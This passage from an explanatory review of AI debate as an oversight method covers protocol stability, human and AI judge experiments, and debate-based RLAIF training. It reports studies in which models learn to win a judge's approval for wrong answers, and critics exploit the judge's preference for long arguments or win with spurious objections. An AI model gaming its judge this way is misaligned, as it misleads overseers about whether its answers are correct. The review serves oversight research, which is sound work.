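An argument with a low ρ is stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove that majority, so ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim. An argument that needs ten separate claims all to be true has a ρ of 10, so a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

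The reward an honest Alice can count on shrinks quickly as ρ rises. When a claim is broken down through three levels, the reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The protocol protects the judge against obfuscated falsehoods, but a true answer loses if every argument for it is too unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't distinguish such arguments from false ones under the protocol.

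The proof has other limits. Its bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each step. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few parts at a time. The proof also assumes that the person's final verdict is correct. The July 2026 version fixes an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

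Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions one model and rejects its claim as soon as a check fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but because people make mistakes, it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. Suppose a conference schedule should meet 100 requirements and breaks ten. If the person makes 20 checks, each on a requirement picked at random from all 100, the schedule has a 12% chance of passing them all. But if the person wrongly fails a met requirement 3% of the time, a perfect schedule has only a 54% chance of passing. An opponent who knows where the mistake is can reduce this problem by pointing it out, because the judge then needs far fewer checks.

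### People who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which the judges already had opinions, as they rarely would about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. One claim was that homemade cloth masks filter the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o, with sources to cite, debated before 34 judges with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics.

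Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The difference between debate and consultancy was largest for people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell to about 56% after consultancy. Sceptics also did better after debate, at 69.0% compared with 64.3% after consultancy, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Consultancy did the most damage when the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of those judgments were still correct at the end. A judge in a debate also hears the case for the wrong answer, but hears an opponent rebut it.

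Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar pattern in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 judgments from people on little-known topics in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

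The judges still chose wrongly in more than two-fifths of the debates. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people voted and the researchers weighted their votes.

The researchers also tested whether a debate on one point changed what people thought about a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0. The result is therefore no evidence that the benefit carried over, though the paper describes it that way.

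### AI judges that check and AI judges that don't

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, and the results were more mixed than their title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In most settings, debate didn't help the AI judges as much as it had helped people.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates the successes from the failures. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy of the model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison case, the judge read arguments only from the model that wrote the solution.

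The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, the average of its F1 for identifying correct solutions and its F1 for identifying wrong ones. The table also gives the share of problems that each model solved by itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
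| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The gain depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked what the critic said. A large gap in problem-solving ability wasn't enough, since the last pair had a wider gap than the larger Qwen pair but gained nothing.

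In the successful pairs, a critic might give an input that made the program fail, and the judge would work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. There, the judge checked solutions much less often after a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were a witness statement.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis. They also can't fully distinguish it from the possibility that more capable models are better at everything the task requires.

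### Training models to win approval

The experiments so far used models that had already finished training. Developers would like to train new models on a judge's verdicts, but this would push the models to win whether or not their answers are true. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that this can reward answers that are convincing but wrong.

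Khan and colleagues saw a similar effect without any training. They had consultants write more versions of each argument and keep the most persuasive. This helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, and the judge became less accurate. When debaters chose their arguments the same way, the judge became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more.

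Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate still helps when the judge's verdicts are used for training. They used RLAIF, the version of RLHF with an AI judge, to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the model's final answers were correct, and the reward was the share of eight verdicts that accepted the answer. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

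When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. The critic's reward was the share of verdicts that rejected the solution. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The 2-point gain is modest, but accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak during further training. That matters for tasks without an answer key, where a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

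This worked only after the researchers limited the critic's length. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake clearly.

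Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training made answers more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections. An important difference is that the problems in this experiment were easier, and the model could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers limited how much the model could reason before answering.

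### Why the results differ

Some of the differences come from what the judge lacks. A judge who can't read the story learns facts from every honest quotation, while a judge who can already see the whole maths problem gains only if a debater notices something the judge missed and the judge recognises the debater is right. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had itself made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

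The judges also differed in their accuracy before the debate. People in the study by Carro and colleagues started at 41.3%, partly because the researchers had balanced true and false beliefs. In the results above, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at about 85%, which left less room for a good argument to raise their accuracy and more room for a persuasive bad one to lower it.

Debate looks much better when compared with a consultant that is assigned the wrong answer half the time than with one that argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. A judge who always believes the first consultant will be right 50% of the time. When Kenton and colleagues counted only cases of the second kind, the consultant's answer was correct for 84% of the questions without a hidden text or an image, so the same judge would score 84% on those questions.

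Yet the second consultant would be a poor source of training rewards, because it convinced its judges about as easily when its chosen answer was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest that, before relying on debate, people test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge checks what the critic says.
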